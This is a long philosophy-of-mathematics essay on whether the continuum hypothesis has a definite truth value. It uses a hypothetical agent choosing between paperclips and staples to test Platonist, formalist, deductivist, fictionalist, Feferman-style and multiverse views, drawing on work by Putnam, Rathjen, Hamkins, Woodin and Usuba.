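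Now let s encode the correct value of every measurable physical quantity at every point of space and time with rational coordinates. The resulting model agrees with every measurement anyone could make, and it satisfies V = L, the statement that every set is constructible. A realist might exclude this model by adding "V ≠ L" to the axioms. Putnam objects that a realist takes V = L to be true or false whatever axioms we adopt, so the realist cannot settle the question by adopting one.

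Putnam thinks that similar arguments apply to CH. On the interpretation just described, CH is true and the agent should make paperclips. Forcing over this countable model gives another model, with the same whole numbers and measurements, in which CH is false. On that interpretation the agent should make staples. Nothing in the agent's axioms or sensors distinguishes the two. Second-order axioms don't help, according to Putnam, because one can also interpret their variables as ranging over only some of the collections. He thinks that saying our words refer to whatever stands in the right causal relation to them is "just adding more theory", and that the word "causal" needs interpreting as well.

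### Does Putnam's argument work?

In 2001, Timothy Bays objected to the mathematics in Putnam's argument. At one step Putnam applies the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem to L to get a countable model, but the theorem applies only to models that are sets, and L is too large to be a set. Putnam cannot repair this step within ZFC because, as Hamkins mentions in another context, ZFC cannot prove that any model of ZFC exists if ZFC is consistent. Putnam therefore needs a stronger assumption, such as an inaccessible cardinal. Bays pointed out that if we add this assumption to the theory we accept, Putnam needs a still stronger one to produce an unintended model of the enlarged theory, so he always has to assume more than the theory he reinterprets.

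This shows that Putnam cannot derive his result from the axioms of ZFC alone. It helps Gödel less, because he accepted inaccessible cardinals. Large cardinals cause Putnam another problem, because Dana Scott proved in 1961 that if there is a measurable cardinal, some sets are not constructible. So no interpretation can satisfy a theory that implies there is a measurable cardinal and also make V = L true. But the agent's goal is about CH, which such a theory still leaves open, by the result of Levy and Solovay described earlier.

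David Lewis gave the best-known philosophical reply in 1984. He argued that some candidates for the meaning of a word are more natural than others because they correspond to real similarities and differences in the world, while the rest are gerrymandered. Putnam would say that this is more theory in need of interpretation. Lewis answered that the correct interpretation has to favour the more natural candidates whether or not anyone adds a sentence saying so to our theory. I think this is a good answer. If there is a single universe of sets, it also seems plausible that membership in the whole universe is a more natural candidate than membership in some countable fragment with an arbitrary boundary. But this gives no independent reason to believe there is a single universe.

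Gaifman (2004), in *Non-standard models in a broader perspective*, thinks that arguments like Putnam's are either irrelevant or incoherent. One might find them incoherent because Putnam seems to rely on the ordinary meanings of his words when he calls his model countable and says that it contains every number in a given collection. If those words have no definite meaning, it is hard to tell what he has proved. Putnam would answer that he is reducing the realist's picture to absurdity. He does not himself believe that our words lack meaning until someone chooses a model for them.

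The argument may also prove too much. Putnam has a general version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*, on which any consistent, observationally perfect theory of an infinite world comes out true under some interpretation. He applies it to the words "cat" and "dog", and it would apply equally to "paperclip". The agent would then have no definite goal about paperclips either. Most people will conclude that Putnam has left out something that fixes the meaning of "paperclip", most obviously our causal contact with paperclips. But sets are abstract and cause nothing, so whatever fixes the meaning of "paperclip" may not fix the meaning of "set", unless Lewis's natural candidates can fix meaning without causal contact.

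### The goal if Putnam is right

Suppose that Putnam is right about sets and that causal contact fixes the meaning of "paperclip". The agent then knows what its possible products are, but the condition for choosing between them has no definite meaning. On some acceptable interpretations paperclips score 1,000, and on others staples do. Gödel's universe might still exist, with CH true or false in it, but the agent's instruction would not be about that universe in particular. This argument does not apply to the goal about whether ZFC is consistent, because all the models in Putnam's theorem have the ordinary whole numbers and therefore agree about which derivations exist.

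Putnam proposed that we understand a language by knowing how to verify its sentences, and that models are constructions within our theories, understood through our descriptions of them. On this view V = L might be what he called a "soft fact", one that depends partly on our interests and decisions. If CH were also a soft fact, the agent's own mathematical choices might help determine whether it should have made paperclips. Putnam denied that anyone could sit down in a study and simply decide that V = L is true. But he admitted that he had no ordinary word for what happens instead, since neither "decision" nor "convention" was literally right.

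## What could the goal mean if there are no mathematical facts beyond proof?

If there is no universe of sets in which CH could be true or false, the agent still has to decide what to do with its wire. Philosophers who reject Platonism disagree about what a sentence like CH means, and the meaning of the agent's instruction depends on which account is used.

### Symbols without a subject

On the strictest version of formalism, mathematics is a game played with symbols according to rules. CH is then a string of symbols that is neither true nor false, just as a chess move is neither true nor false, so "if CH is true" gives the agent no condition to check. One can ask whether the rules allow a player to derive the string, but that is not the condition in the instruction.

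Many formalists would reject this description of their view. In *Formalism 25*, Katz, Kuhlemann and colleagues (2025) defend Abraham Robinson, the logician who founded nonstandard analysis, against Erhardt, who argued in a 2024 article that Robinson's rejection of infinite totalities undermined his own mathematics and that he reduced mathematics to a game. Katz and colleagues reply that Robinson's phrase "uninterpretable games with symbols" described what an intuitionist might think of classical mathematicians. When Robinson called theories of infinite totalities "meaningless", he meant that their terms refer to nothing, either in the physical world or in a Platonic one. He advised mathematicians to carry on and "act as if infinite totalities really existed".

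This advice works for most applied mathematics. Robinson thought it was enough to have rules for applying the relevant parts of a theory to the empirical world. The agent has such a rule, which links CH to paperclips and its negation to staples, but it can't apply the rule because it can prove neither CH nor its negation. If it acts as if infinite totalities existed, it can prove "CH or not CH" by classical logic and conclude that one of the two products is worth 1,000, but it can't work out which. Robinson would not have expected an answer, since he took the independence of CH to suggest that "the universe of sets" refers to nothing.

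### Deductivism

Deductivists give CH a meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deductivism in the Philosophy of Mathematics*, they take a mathematical sentence to state that it follows from suitable axioms, so "2 is prime" means that the sentence "2 is prime" follows from the axioms of arithmetic. If the axioms are ZFC, the agent has a fixed-system proof goal, whose success depends on what is provable in one named theory that never changes. The agent should make paperclips if ZFC proves CH, and staples if ZFC proves the negation of CH.

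If ZFC is consistent, it proves neither CH (Cohen's result) nor the negation of CH (Gödel's result), so paperclips and staples both score 0. If ZFC is inconsistent, it proves every sentence, so both conditions hold and the agent scores 1,000 with either product. The goal therefore never favours one product over the other, and the agent's only reason to use the wire is the chance that ZFC is inconsistent.

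A deductivist might try to make sense of the instruction by reading "CH is false" as "ZFC does not prove CH". Staples then score 1,000, because ZFC does not prove CH. But the instruction could also be phrased as "make paperclips if the negation of CH is false and staples if the negation is true", which we would ordinarily take to mean the same thing. On the deductivist's reading, this version favours paperclips, because ZFC does not prove the negation of CH either. The agent's choice would therefore depend on how someone phrased the goal.

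The encyclopedia entry treats undecided sentences as the most serious objection to deductivism. Such a sentence and its negation both come out false, although mathematicians assume, at least in arithmetic, that exactly one of them is true. One could replace ZFC with ideal axioms that decide everything, but then no mechanical procedure could recognise the proofs, and the entry says this amounts to abandoning deductivism. Replacing provability with second-order consequence would give the agent an answer only if "every collection" has a definite meaning, and anyone who denies that there is a fact about CH will probably deny that too.

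Haskell Curry, who defended a version of deductivism in 1951, held that all formal systems are on a par. On his view, CH is true relative to ZFC with V = L and false relative to ZFC with the negation of CH. The set theorist Asaf Karagila makes a similar point about structures in *Is the Continuum Hypothesis a definite problem?*. He compares CH to the question "What is for dinner?" before anyone has started cooking. The question is a good one, but it needs more information. On either view, the agent's instruction is incomplete until someone specifies the system or structure.

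The instruction is about wire as well as sets, which raises a further difficulty. Sider, in *Set Theoretic Platonism*, considers the statement that a certain person has a mass of 77 kilograms. The axioms of pure mathematics imply nothing about anyone's mass, so the deductivist has to add axioms about mass, and these have to be right, not arbitrary stipulations. The encyclopedia entry suggests combining mathematics and science in one total theory. For the agent, this theory would include ZFC, a count of what the agent has made, and the scoring rule. If the agent has made 1,000 paperclips, the theory proves that its score is either 1,000 or 0, but not which. If it has made 500 of each, the theory proves that its score is 500, because this follows both from CH and from its negation.

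So an even split scores 0 if the deductivist translates only the condition, and 500 if they translate the whole statement about the score. The second reading seems closer to what the person who gave the instruction would have wanted, and it gives a cautious agent a reason to split the wire.

### Fictions and conventions

Fictionalists think that mathematics is a story about things that don't exist. Hartry Field introduced the modern version in *Science Without Numbers* (1980). Suppose we take CH literally. If there are no sets, then no set has an intermediate size, so CH is true and the agent should make paperclips. But CH can also be stated as "there is a one-to-one pairing between the real numbers and the countable ordinals". If there are no sets, there are no pairings, so in this form CH is false and the agent should make staples. ZFC proves that the two forms are equivalent, but a fictionalist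 thinks ZFC belongs to the story and isn't literally true.

The fictionalist should therefore read the condition as "CH holds in the story of sets". Hamlet presumably has either an even or an odd number of hairs on his head, but nothing in the play settles which. Similarly, "CH or not CH" holds in the story given by ZFC, but neither CH nor its negation does. Mathematicians may have a richer story in mind than the axioms convey, but this would help the agent only if the richer story settled CH.

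According to conventionalists, the rules of our language make mathematical sentences true. Rudolf Carnap's principle of tolerance, from the 1930s, allows everyone to construct whatever form of language they like, as long as they state its rules clearly. Jared Warren defends a recent version of conventionalism in *Shadows of Syntax* (2020). Conventionalists need not say that CH is *about* rules, just as "bachelors are unmarried" is not about English. But if our rules for the word "set" amount to the axioms of ZFC, they do not settle whether CH is true. The two conditions in the instruction are then neither true nor false, whereas on the deductivist's reading both are false. Carnap would let the agent adopt a language whose rules settle CH, though that might not satisfy the original goal.

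### Feferman on arbitrary sets

Solomon Feferman thought that no fuller account of sets would settle CH. In his 2011 lecture *Is the Continuum Hypothesis a Definite Mathematical Problem?*, he described mathematics as a human activity that deals with more or less clear conceptions of structures. He considered the conception of the whole numbers clear enough to give every arithmetical statement a truth value. But CH concerns arbitrary sets of real numbers, including those nobody could define, and he thought the concept of an arbitrary set of real numbers was essentially indefinite.

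Feferman (1997), in *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, called his view that CH is not definite a gut feeling based on history and philosophy. The history included Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay's theorem about large cardinals and the many failures to settle CH. His philosophical reason was that if CH is definite, it must be about something, and he rejected the standard account of what that is, Gödel's Platonism.

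Failures to settle a statement are weak evidence by themselves that it has no answer. As Paul Blain Levy points out, nobody can find out whether Cleopatra ate an even number of grapes, but we don't conclude that there is no answer. Feferman's argument depends mainly on whether the concept of an "arbitrary set" is clear, and people who find it clear have little reason to accept his conclusion.

Feferman was also claiming more than that "set" needs a better definition. Shapiro (2025), in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, discusses the word "mother". Before one woman could provide an egg and another carry the child, nothing in the use of the word determined which of them would be the mother. Shapiro tentatively proposes that "set" is or was open in a similar way, and that mathematicians have sharpened it in various ways. Feferman thought nobody could sharpen "arbitrary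 set" without violating what the concept is supposed to be about. For example, we could restrict attention to the sets that formulas define, but CH is also about the sets that no formula defines.

### Rathjen's theorem

To make his claim precise, Feferman suggested using classical logic for the definite part of mathematics and intuitionistic logic for the rest. If a statement A is definite, it is true or false, so "A or not A" holds. Classical logic guarantees this for every statement, but intuitionistic logic does not. We can then ask whether the resulting theory proves "A or not A".

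One such theory, T, treats each set as a definite collection but the universe of all sets as unfinished. Classical logic therefore applies to statements that quantify only over the members of given sets. T has an axiom that the real numbers form a set, but it has no power set axiom, so it does not guarantee a set of all sets of real numbers. CH quantifies over all sets of real numbers, and Feferman conjectured that T does not prove "CH or not CH". Rathjen proved the conjecture in *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (2014).

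Showing that T proves neither CH nor its negation would not have been enough. For example, T proves that ZFC is either consistent or inconsistent, without proving which. Rathjen (2019), in *The scope of Feferman's semi-intuitionistic set theories and his second conjecture*, notes that T also proves "A or not A" when A is projective determinacy, a closely studied principle about infinite games.

Rathjen's proof begins with a method for turning any derivation in T into a procedure for computing with sets. If T proved "CH or not CH", the method would yield a procedure that takes the set of real numbers as input and outputs whether CH or its negation holds. The procedure would have to work in every universe L[A], a version of Gödel's L in which the formulas that define new sets may also use a chosen set A.

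Rathjen takes a universe in which CH fails and codes its real numbers into a set C of ordinals. CH also fails in L[C], so the procedure must output "not CH" there. It finishes at some stage of the construction, so it uses only information from below some ordinal ρ. Rathjen then uses forcing to reach a larger universe that has the same real numbers but satisfies CH, and codes the pairings he needs into a set E of ordinals above ρ. CH is true in the universe built from C and E, but the procedure receives the same input and uses the same information as before, so it again outputs "not CH". So no such procedure exists, and T does not prove "CH or not CH".

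In T, the agent can't prove that 1,000 paperclips have a score. Suppose it could, and call the score s, which is 1,000 if CH holds and 0 if it doesn't. T proves that s either equals 1,000 or doesn't. If s is not 1,000, then CH does not hold. If s is 1,000, then "not CH" leads to a contradiction, and CH follows by Markov's principle, another axiom of T. Either way, T would prove "CH or not CH", which Rathjen showed it does not. In ZFC, by contrast, the agent can prove that its paperclips are worth either 1,000 or 0. An even split of the wire still provably scores 500 in T, because 500 satisfies both parts of the scoring rule.

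The theorem does not show that CH lacks a truth value. T cannot prove that "CH or not CH" is false, since intuitionistic logic refutes the negation of any sentence of the form "A or not A". If we add the power set axiom to T, then CH quantifies only over members of given sets, so "CH or not CH" follows. Someone who believes that all the sets of real numbers form a definite collection will accept this axiom, and the theorem will not persuade them that CH lacks a truth value.

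The theorem shows that Feferman's position is stable in one respect. T includes a form of the axiom of choice strong enough to imply classical logic for statements about given sets, but this axiom and the others in T together do not imply "CH or not CH". Rathjen says he is offering new evidence and that readers will have to form their own conclusions about the status of CH.

### Levy's price for doubting CH

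Feferman was confident that ZFC is consistent. If Levy is right that doubt about CH should extend to the consistency of third-order arithmetic, Feferman was not entitled to this confidence. Levy accepts only proof and intuition as grounds for mathematical belief. The relevant intuition is that a function from one set to another consists of independent arbitrary choices, one for each member of the first set. If we trust it, then third-order arithmetic describes something real and is therefore consistent, CH is true or false, and the axiom of choice is true. If we don't, we need another reason to believe that third-order arithmetic is consistent. The published consistency proofs don't provide one, because they rely on definitions that quantify over all sets of sets of whole numbers, and a sceptic about CH would surely not accept such definitions.

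Levy concludes that the sceptic should not believe even that third-order arithmetic has no contradiction derivable in fewer than 10^(10^100) steps, though he does not mean that the sceptic should expect one. Moving to intuitionistic logic does not help the sceptic, because a suitable intuitionistic version of the theory is consistent exactly when the classical one is. Levy quotes a similar challenge to Field from Michael Dummett, who says that most people believe set theory is consistent because they think they have at least a hazy picture of a model of it. Field can't give this reason because he does not believe in sets.

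The weakest part of the argument is that Levy gives no weight to inductive evidence. He says we should doubt that Goldbach's conjecture holds for the next unchecked even number, although people have verified it up to about 4 × 10^18. This may be a good standard for what to call a theorem, but it is a poor one for an agent deciding what to do with some wire. Mathematicians have used ZFC for about a century without finding a contradiction, which seems good evidence that there isn't a short one. We have no comparable evidence about CH, since no calculation could refute it. So a sceptic can reasonably be confident that ZFC is consistent while doubting that CH has a truth value.

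A sceptic could also accept Levy's conclusion and work in T, which is weaker than third-order arithmetic with the axiom of choice. The deductivist's agent would then be less sure that ZFC is consistent. This would give it more reason to use its wire, but still no reason to prefer paperclips to staples.

### Does the formalist still need facts about provability?

The deductivist's result for the wire depends on there being no derivation of CH from ZFC, however long. This looks like a mathematical fact about infinitely many possible derivations. If the deductivist translates it too, it becomes the claim that some axioms imply there is no such derivation, and that claim also needs translating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that deductivists must stop the regress at the start by accepting determinate, non-mathematical facts about what follows from what.

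Haim Gaifman argued in 2012 that formalists face a similar demand. "CH is provable" and "ZFC is consistent" correspond to statements about whole numbers, so he thought that anyone who uses such statements is committed to arithmetical facts. Katz and colleagues disagree, because we can check a particular derivation line by line without any view about the totality of derivations. For general claims, they suggest that a formalist can reason in a weak theory of arithmetic. Such a claim counts as true if it can be proved by induction in that theory and false if there is a counterexample, with no guarantee of either. They also accuse Gaifman of arguing in a circle, because independence results don't show that some truths are beyond our knowledge unless undecided statements are already true or false.

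The charge of circularity seems fair, but if Katz and colleagues are right, the agent's proof goal has a problem too. The weak theory can prove that any derivation of CH from ZFC would lead to a contradiction in ZFC. To conclude that no such derivation exists, the agent also needs to know that ZFC is consistent, and if ZFC is consistent, the weak theory cannot prove that it is. So unless someone finds a contradiction in ZFC, "ZFC proves CH" is neither true nor false on their account, and 1,000 paperclips again have no definite score.

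We could instead give the agent a goal about particular written proofs. The goal might be to make paperclips if someone has written a correct derivation of CH from ZFC by a certain date, and staples if someone has written one of CH's negation. Even a strict formalist can accept this goal as definite, because the agent only has to check the derivations that exist on that date. But if the agent believes that ZFC is consistent, it will expect to find neither derivation.

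## If there are many universes of sets, which of them is the goal about?

On the multiverse view, CH is true in some universes of sets and false in others, so the agent needs to know which universe determines whether it should make paperclips or staples. This differs from the formalist's problem, which is that there is no fact about CH for the goal to depend on.

### Hamkins's multiverse

Hamkins holds that there are many distinct concepts of set, each with its own universe, and that these universes exist in the same sense that a Platonist thinks the single universe does. They include Gödel's L and the forcing extensions of every universe in the multiverse, which are the larger universes that Cohen's method produces from it. Different statements about sets are true in different universes, but these universes are not physical places, so the agent has the same 1,000 units of wire whichever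 one we consider.

Cohen started from a countable model, and everyone agrees that such a model has forcing extensions. The dispute is over whether V, the universe of all sets, has them too. Someone who believes in a single universe has to say that it doesn't, because there are no sets outside V to add. Yet set theorists can work out from within V what would be true in an extension of V, and they reason as if the extension existed. Hamkins compares this with the square root of −1, which mathematicians used in calculations long before they accepted it as a number, and with non-Euclidean geometry, which they first treated as a reinterpretation of the word "line" within Euclidean space. He admits that one could consistently regard every forcing extension as a simulation inside V, but he thinks it is simpler to accept the extensions as real.

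The comparison with the square root of −1 is imperfect. Mathematicians can build a full copy of the complex numbers out of pairs of real numbers, so anyone who believes in real numbers has little reason to reject complex ones. V provably contains no full copy of its own forcing extensions, as Hamkins points out, so accepting them is a bigger step.

### Switches and buttons

Hamkins and Benedikt Löwe classify every statement of set theory as a switch, a button or the negation of a button, according to how it behaves under forcing. A statement is a switch if, however much forcing we have already done, we can make it true or false by forcing to a larger universe. It is a button if we can make it true in a way that keeps it true in all further forcing extensions. For example, "some set is not constructible" is a button. If every set is constructible, adding a generic set makes the statement true,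 and no further forcing removes that set or makes it constructible.

CH is a switch. We turn it off by adding ℵ₂ new real numbers, as Cohen did. We turn it on by starting in a universe where CH is false and adding a list of real numbers with one entry for each of the ℵ₁ countable ordinals. CH is true if every real number is on the list. Forcing describes the list through pieces that each fix countably many entries. We can always extend a piece to include any given real number, so the finished list contains all the real numbers of the original universe.

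We still have to check that we haven't added new real numbers that are missing from the list. Suppose X were a new set of whole numbers. Some piece of the list determines whether 0 belongs to X, a larger piece determines whether 1 does, and so on. Combining these countably many countable pieces gives another countable piece, which determines all of X. That piece belongs to the original universe, so X does too and is not new.

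The set of intermediate size that made CH false is still there, but the larger universe contains a pairing between it and the real numbers. We can then add ℵ₂ new real numbers to make CH false again, and keep alternating as many times as we like.

Hamkins concludes that CH is a settled question. In his view, the answer is what set theorists know about where CH holds and where it fails, how to make it hold or fail, and which other statements can be true alongside CH or its negation. An agent could know all of this and still not know what to do with its wire, because this answer isn't a yes or a no.

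### The dream solution

The agent might wait for a new axiom that settles CH. In what Hamkins calls the dream solution, someone finds a principle that is obviously true of sets and then proves CH or its negation from it. Hamkins (2012), in *Is the Dream Solution of the Continuum Hypothesis Attainable?*, argues that this can no longer happen. Set theorists have spent decades working in universes where CH is true and in others where it is false, and they find both kinds entirely satisfactory. If they learned that a proposed axiom implied CH or its negation, they would stop finding the axiom obvious, because it would rule out universes that they know well.

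His main example is an axiom that Chris Freiling proposed in 1986. Suppose a function f assigns a countable set of real numbers, f(x), to each real number x. We throw two darts at random, and they land at x and y. Since f(x) is countable, the second dart almost surely misses it. The order of the throws should not matter, so the first dart almost surely misses f(y) as well. Freiling's axiom of symmetry makes only the weaker claim that for every such f there are numbers x and y, neither of which belongs to the set assigned to the other.

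The axiom implies that CH is false. If CH is true, we can order the real numbers so that each has only countably many predecessors. Let f(x) be the set of x and its predecessors. Then for any two real numbers, the earlier one belongs to the later one's set, which contradicts the axiom.

Few mathematicians accepted Freiling's dart argument as a refutation of CH. They objected that it assumes certain sets of points in the plane have a well-defined area, and they knew many sets that have none. Freiling had anticipated the objection and replied that his intuition about darts is more basic than any theory of area. Hamkins does not take a side. He presents the episode as evidence of how set theorists will treat any such proposal. He also mentions the principle that a larger set always has more subsets. Many mathematicians find it obvious, but set theorists decline to adopt it as an axiom because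 they know many universes where it fails, including Cohen's original model of the negation of CH.

In *Hierarchical Multiverse of Sets*, Cevik (2023) reports that Koellner denies that set theorists ever had such a dream. Another difficulty is that Hamkins is predicting what set theorists will accept. If there is only one universe, their experience of the others is of simulations, and their reluctance to accept an axiom has no bearing on whether it is true. (Hamkins himself thinks that CH could have become an axiom if the history of mathematics had gone differently.) The argument gives the agent a good reason not to wait for mathematicians to agree, but a much weaker reason to think there is no fact for them to agree on.

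### Every universe or some universe

If the agent accepts the multiverse, it needs to know which universes its goal is about. The table shows its score on five readings of the instruction. On the fourth, the goal is only about a "core" universe contained in all the others. On the fifth, the agent assigns weights to universes, and w is the total weight of those where CH is true.

| Where CH has to be true (for paperclips) or false (for staples) | 1,000 paperclips | 1,000 staples | 500 of each |
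|---|---|---|---|
| In every universe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In at least one universe | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| In the agent's own universe | 1,000 or 0 | 0 or 1,000 | 500 |
| In the core | 1,000 or 0 | 0 or 1,000 | 500 |
| In a weighted share of universes | 1,000w | 1,000(1 − w) | 500 |

On the first reading, CH is neither true nor false, so the agent scores nothing, whatever it makes. This matches the deductivist's result because, if the multiverse contains every model of ZFC, a statement is true in every universe exactly when ZFC proves it. As Koellner notes, "ZFC is consistent" then has no truth value either, so even the agent with a goal about consistency would have the same problem.

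The agent could instead apply the condition to the whole statement about its score, as on the deductivist's reading. An even split of the wire would then score 500 in every universe.

One can reach the same position without believing in many universes. Horsten (2020), in *Boolean-Valued Sets as Arbitrary Objects*, explores the idea that there is one universe of sets, which can be in many incompatible states. He compares it to an arbitrary whole number strictly between 3 and 6, which can be 4 or 5 but is not really either. A statement is true if it holds in all the states, so CH, which holds in some and fails in others, is neither true nor false. On this view, it would be a mistake for the agent to ask which state the universe is actually in, just as it would be to ask whether the arbitrary number is actually even.

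On the second reading, both conditions hold, because CH is true in at least one universe and false in at least one other. Every unit of wire then counts toward the goal whichever product the agent makes from it, so the agent should use all its wire but has no reason to prefer one product over the other.

### Woodin's objection to the generic multiverse

We can make the goal about consistency definite again by counting fewer universes. The generic multiverse consists of a starting universe and every universe we can reach from it by repeatedly moving up to forcing extensions and down to grounds. A universe is a ground of each of its forcing extensions. Forcing never changes which arithmetical statements are true, so "ZFC is consistent" has the same truth value in all of these universes, while CH holds in some and fails in others. One could then propose that a statement of set theory is true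 if it holds in all of these universes, false if it fails in all of them, and otherwise has no truth value.

W. Hugh Woodin introduced the generic multiverse to criticise this proposal. His argument, as Koellner sets it out, assumes that there are unboundedly many Woodin cardinals, a kind of large cardinal, and that Woodin's Ω Conjecture is true. It concerns statements of the form "every level of the universe has property P", where P can be checked within that level. Woodin proved that a statement of this kind holds throughout the generic multiverse exactly when it is valid in Ω-logic, a logic designed so that forcing cannot change what follows from what. According to the Ω Conjecture, every statement valid in Ω-logic has a "proof" in a special sense, which is a well-behaved set of real numbers.

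Sets of real numbers appear very low in the universe. Woodin used this to show that all generic-multiverse truths of this kind are computable from the generic-multiverse truths about one fixed part of the universe, which contains no sets larger than the first Woodin cardinal. So truths about arbitrarily high levels would add no information to truths about a part near the bottom. Woodin finds this unacceptable because the universe of sets is supposed to be too rich for anyone to describe from below. Alfred Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable rules out any such reduction for a single universe. Woodin (2022) therefore regards a multiverse conception of V as untenable on the basis of the Ω Conjecture.

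A defender of the proposal cannot reply that the Ω Conjecture has no truth value, because Woodin showed that forcing cannot change whether it is true. According to Koellner, denying the conjecture does not help much either, since a closely related statement would support the same argument and there is good evidence for that statement. The defender could accept that truth is reducible in this way, but this fits badly with the belief that ZFC and the large cardinal axioms are simply true. Koellner thinks the best remaining option is to grant that some statements are true even though they fail in parts of the generic multiverse, while insisting that CH has no truth value. But forcing can make any such statement true or make it false, as it can with CH, so the defender has to explain why that statement has a truth value and CH does not. According to *Two Arguments Against the Generic Multiverse*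 (2020), the strength of Woodin's argument depends heavily on one's attitude to the methods and metaphysics of set theory.

Hamkins avoids Woodin's argument because he thinks that each universe has its own facts, and he does not equate truth with truth in every universe. He also denies that his view is a kind of formalism. If the multiverse contained every model of ZFC and a statement were true only if it held in all of them, truth would amount to provability, and the universes would hardly matter. Hamkins says we may prefer some universes to others. His position seems a sufficient reply to Woodin, but it leaves "CH is true" incomplete until someone specifies a universe.

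Woodin criticises the view that truth is what holds throughout the generic multiverse. Even if he is right, an agent could still have a goal about what holds throughout it, because a goal does not have to be an account of truth. However, the agent already knows it will score 0 on this goal.

### The agent's own universe

Hamkins describes adopting a concept of set as jumping inside the corresponding universe, and he treats "V" as a name for whichever universe one currently has in mind. So the goal might be about the universe that the agent has adopted. But an agent that has adopted only ZFC has not picked out a universe, because its axioms hold both in universes where the undecided statement is true and in universes where it is false.

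The agent could pick one out more precisely by describing how to construct it. If the instruction is about the constructible universe, L, the agent should make paperclips, because CH is true there. Every universe has its own L, and on Hamkins's view these can differ even in which arithmetic statements are true, but CH is true in all of them. If the instruction is about L with ℵ₂ generic real numbers added, the agent should make staples. Both goals are definite, but someone who knew enough to specify either universe could have just asked for paperclips or staples.

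### The core

John Steel's axioms for the generic multiverse made it possible to ask about a special universe without constructing it first. He suggested that the generic multiverse might have a core, a universe contained in all the others. His definition of the generic multiverse differs slightly from Woodin's. *The downward directed grounds hypothesis and very large cardinals* (2017) explains that a starting model has only one generic multiverse on Woodin's definition but may have several on Steel's. Blue notes in *The Generic Multiverse Is Not Going Away* that the same statements nevertheless hold in every universe of a generic multiverse on both definitions.

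Usuba's *Extendible cardinals and the mantle* (2018) proves that the generic multiverse has a core if there is an extendible cardinal, which is far larger than a measurable one. In 2015 Usuba had announced a proof that any set of grounds of V has a common ground contained in all of them. It follows, as *From geometry to geology* (2016) explains, that we can reach any universe in the generic multiverse from V in at most two steps, by going down to a ground and then up to a forcing extension. This does not by itself guarantee a smallest ground, because the grounds might go down forever. But if there is an extendible cardinal, then the mantle, which is the collection of sets that belong to every ground of V, is itself a ground. It is therefore the smallest ground and the core of the generic multiverse.

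Forcing does not change the mantle. Suppose one agent works in a universe where CH is true and another works in a forcing extension where CH is false. They disagree about CH, but they mean the same thing by "the core" and must agree about whether CH is true there. So if the instruction is about the core, one column of the original table is again correct.

The agent cannot tell from Usuba's theorem which column that is. Hamkins reports Jonas Reitz's result that any universe has an extension whose only ground is itself, and that this extension can have the same sets as the original up to any chosen level. Such an extension is the core of its own generic multiverse. CH concerns only sets at low levels, so it can be true in some cores and false in others.

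Steel has suggested that the core might be Ultimate-L, a hypothetical universe that would resemble Gödel's L but contain all the large cardinals. Woodin has proposed using Ultimate-L to settle CH as true, so if the core is Ultimate-L, the agent should make paperclips. Bagaria and Ternullo (2020), in *Steel's Programme*, distinguish the claim that the core is Ultimate-L from two further claims, that V is the core and that the resulting theory is the best extension of ZFC. Koellner adds that rival axioms have many of the same advantages, and that at least one of them implies that CH is false.

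It is also doubtful that the core is what people mean by "the universe of sets". Before Usuba's theorem, Hamkins described the hope that removing everything forcing had added would reveal an orderly "ancient paradise". He, Gunter Fuchs and Reitz then proved that every model of ZFC is the mantle of some other model, so we can't conclude anything about a mantle in general except that it satisfies ZFC. The core is also the smallest universe in the generic multiverse, and someone who shares Gödel's generous conception of set may see no reason to prefer the smallest. But they couldn't choose the largest instead, because every universe has a larger forcing extension.

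Blue argues that even if set theorists found the core of the generic multiverse, they should not ignore the other universes, because those universes help to prove theorems about ordinary objects. For example, they can be used to prove that there are two real numbers such that a computer with access to the digits of either one could not compute the other. If there were no such pair, there would be at most ℵ₁ real numbers, because only countably many can be computed from any one of them, and CH would be true. A forcing extension where CH is false must therefore contain such a pair. The statement that a pair exists is simple enough that forcing cannot change its truth value, so the original universe contains one too. An agent could use this method for a goal about computability, but not for a goal about CH, because forcing can change whether CH is true.

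### Weights on universes

On the fifth reading, all the universes count, but some may count more than others. The agent makes paperclips if w, the total weight of the universes where CH is true, is more than one half. The calculation has the same form as one with a probability p for CH, but w doesn't measure uncertainty about which universe is real, because the agent believes that they all are.

We cannot calculate w as the proportion of universes where CH is true, because there is no such proportion. Even Cohen's countable model M has as many forcing extensions where CH is true as there are real numbers, and just as many where it is false. Two infinite collections of the same size have no natural ratio. For example, there are as many multiples of ten as there are other whole numbers. We say that one tenth of whole numbers are multiples of ten only because we count them in their usual order,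 and universes have no usual order. In Hamkins's full multiverse, even the sizes of the collections are not fixed, because every universe is countable from the standpoint of some other universe.

Probability appears in one proof that CH is independent. In 1967 Dana Scott replaced real numbers with random variables, and Horsten describes how each statement then corresponds to an event in a probability space. CH has probability 0 in Scott's space, because he chose one large enough to make CH fail. If we start from a universe where CH is true and choose a small enough space, the probability is 1. So the probability depends on the choice of space and doesn't measure how common CH is in the multiverse.

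The weights might instead express how much the agent cares about each universe. Scott Garrabrant has proposed this for a different multiverse, which contains every world that mathematical laws can describe. He thinks no world in it is more real or more probable than any other, but he cares more about worlds with simpler laws, so he acts much as he would if he thought those worlds more probable. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* agrees that such weights are value judgements but rejects the emphasis on simplicity. One could equally rank worlds by drama, giving half of one's concern to the most dramatic, a quarter to the next, and so on. The essay gives simplicity only about 0.1 per cent of the total weight.

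If we apply this idea to universes of sets, an agent that gives 70 per cent of its concern to universes where CH is true should make paperclips, which have a weighted score of 700. Unlike a probability, this weight is not an estimate of anything, so learning that CH is false in the core would give the agent no reason to change it unless the agent already cared about the core in particular. The weights are part of the goal, so the person who gave the instruction should have supplied them. If they did not, the agent can try to work out what weights they would have chosen, but most people have never considered how much they care about one universe of sets compared with another.

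Cevik makes a less demanding proposal: rank theories and universes by plausibility, without giving them numerical weights. If a theory that implies CH is more plausible than one that implies the negation of CH, that is a reason to favour CH. A ranking could be enough for the agent if one universe ranked highest. But if that universe satisfied CH and the next hundred did not, the agent couldn't decide what to do from the ranking alone.

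### Clarke-Doane's practical question

Clarke-Doane thinks that his pluralism about everything except the whole numbers changes what disputes about axioms are about. On his view, there are sets for which CH holds and sets for which it fails, so asking whether CH is true is pointless once we have said which kind we mean and know what holds there. The only questions left are what we happen to mean by "set", which is a question about language, and which concept of set to use for a given purpose, which is a practical one.

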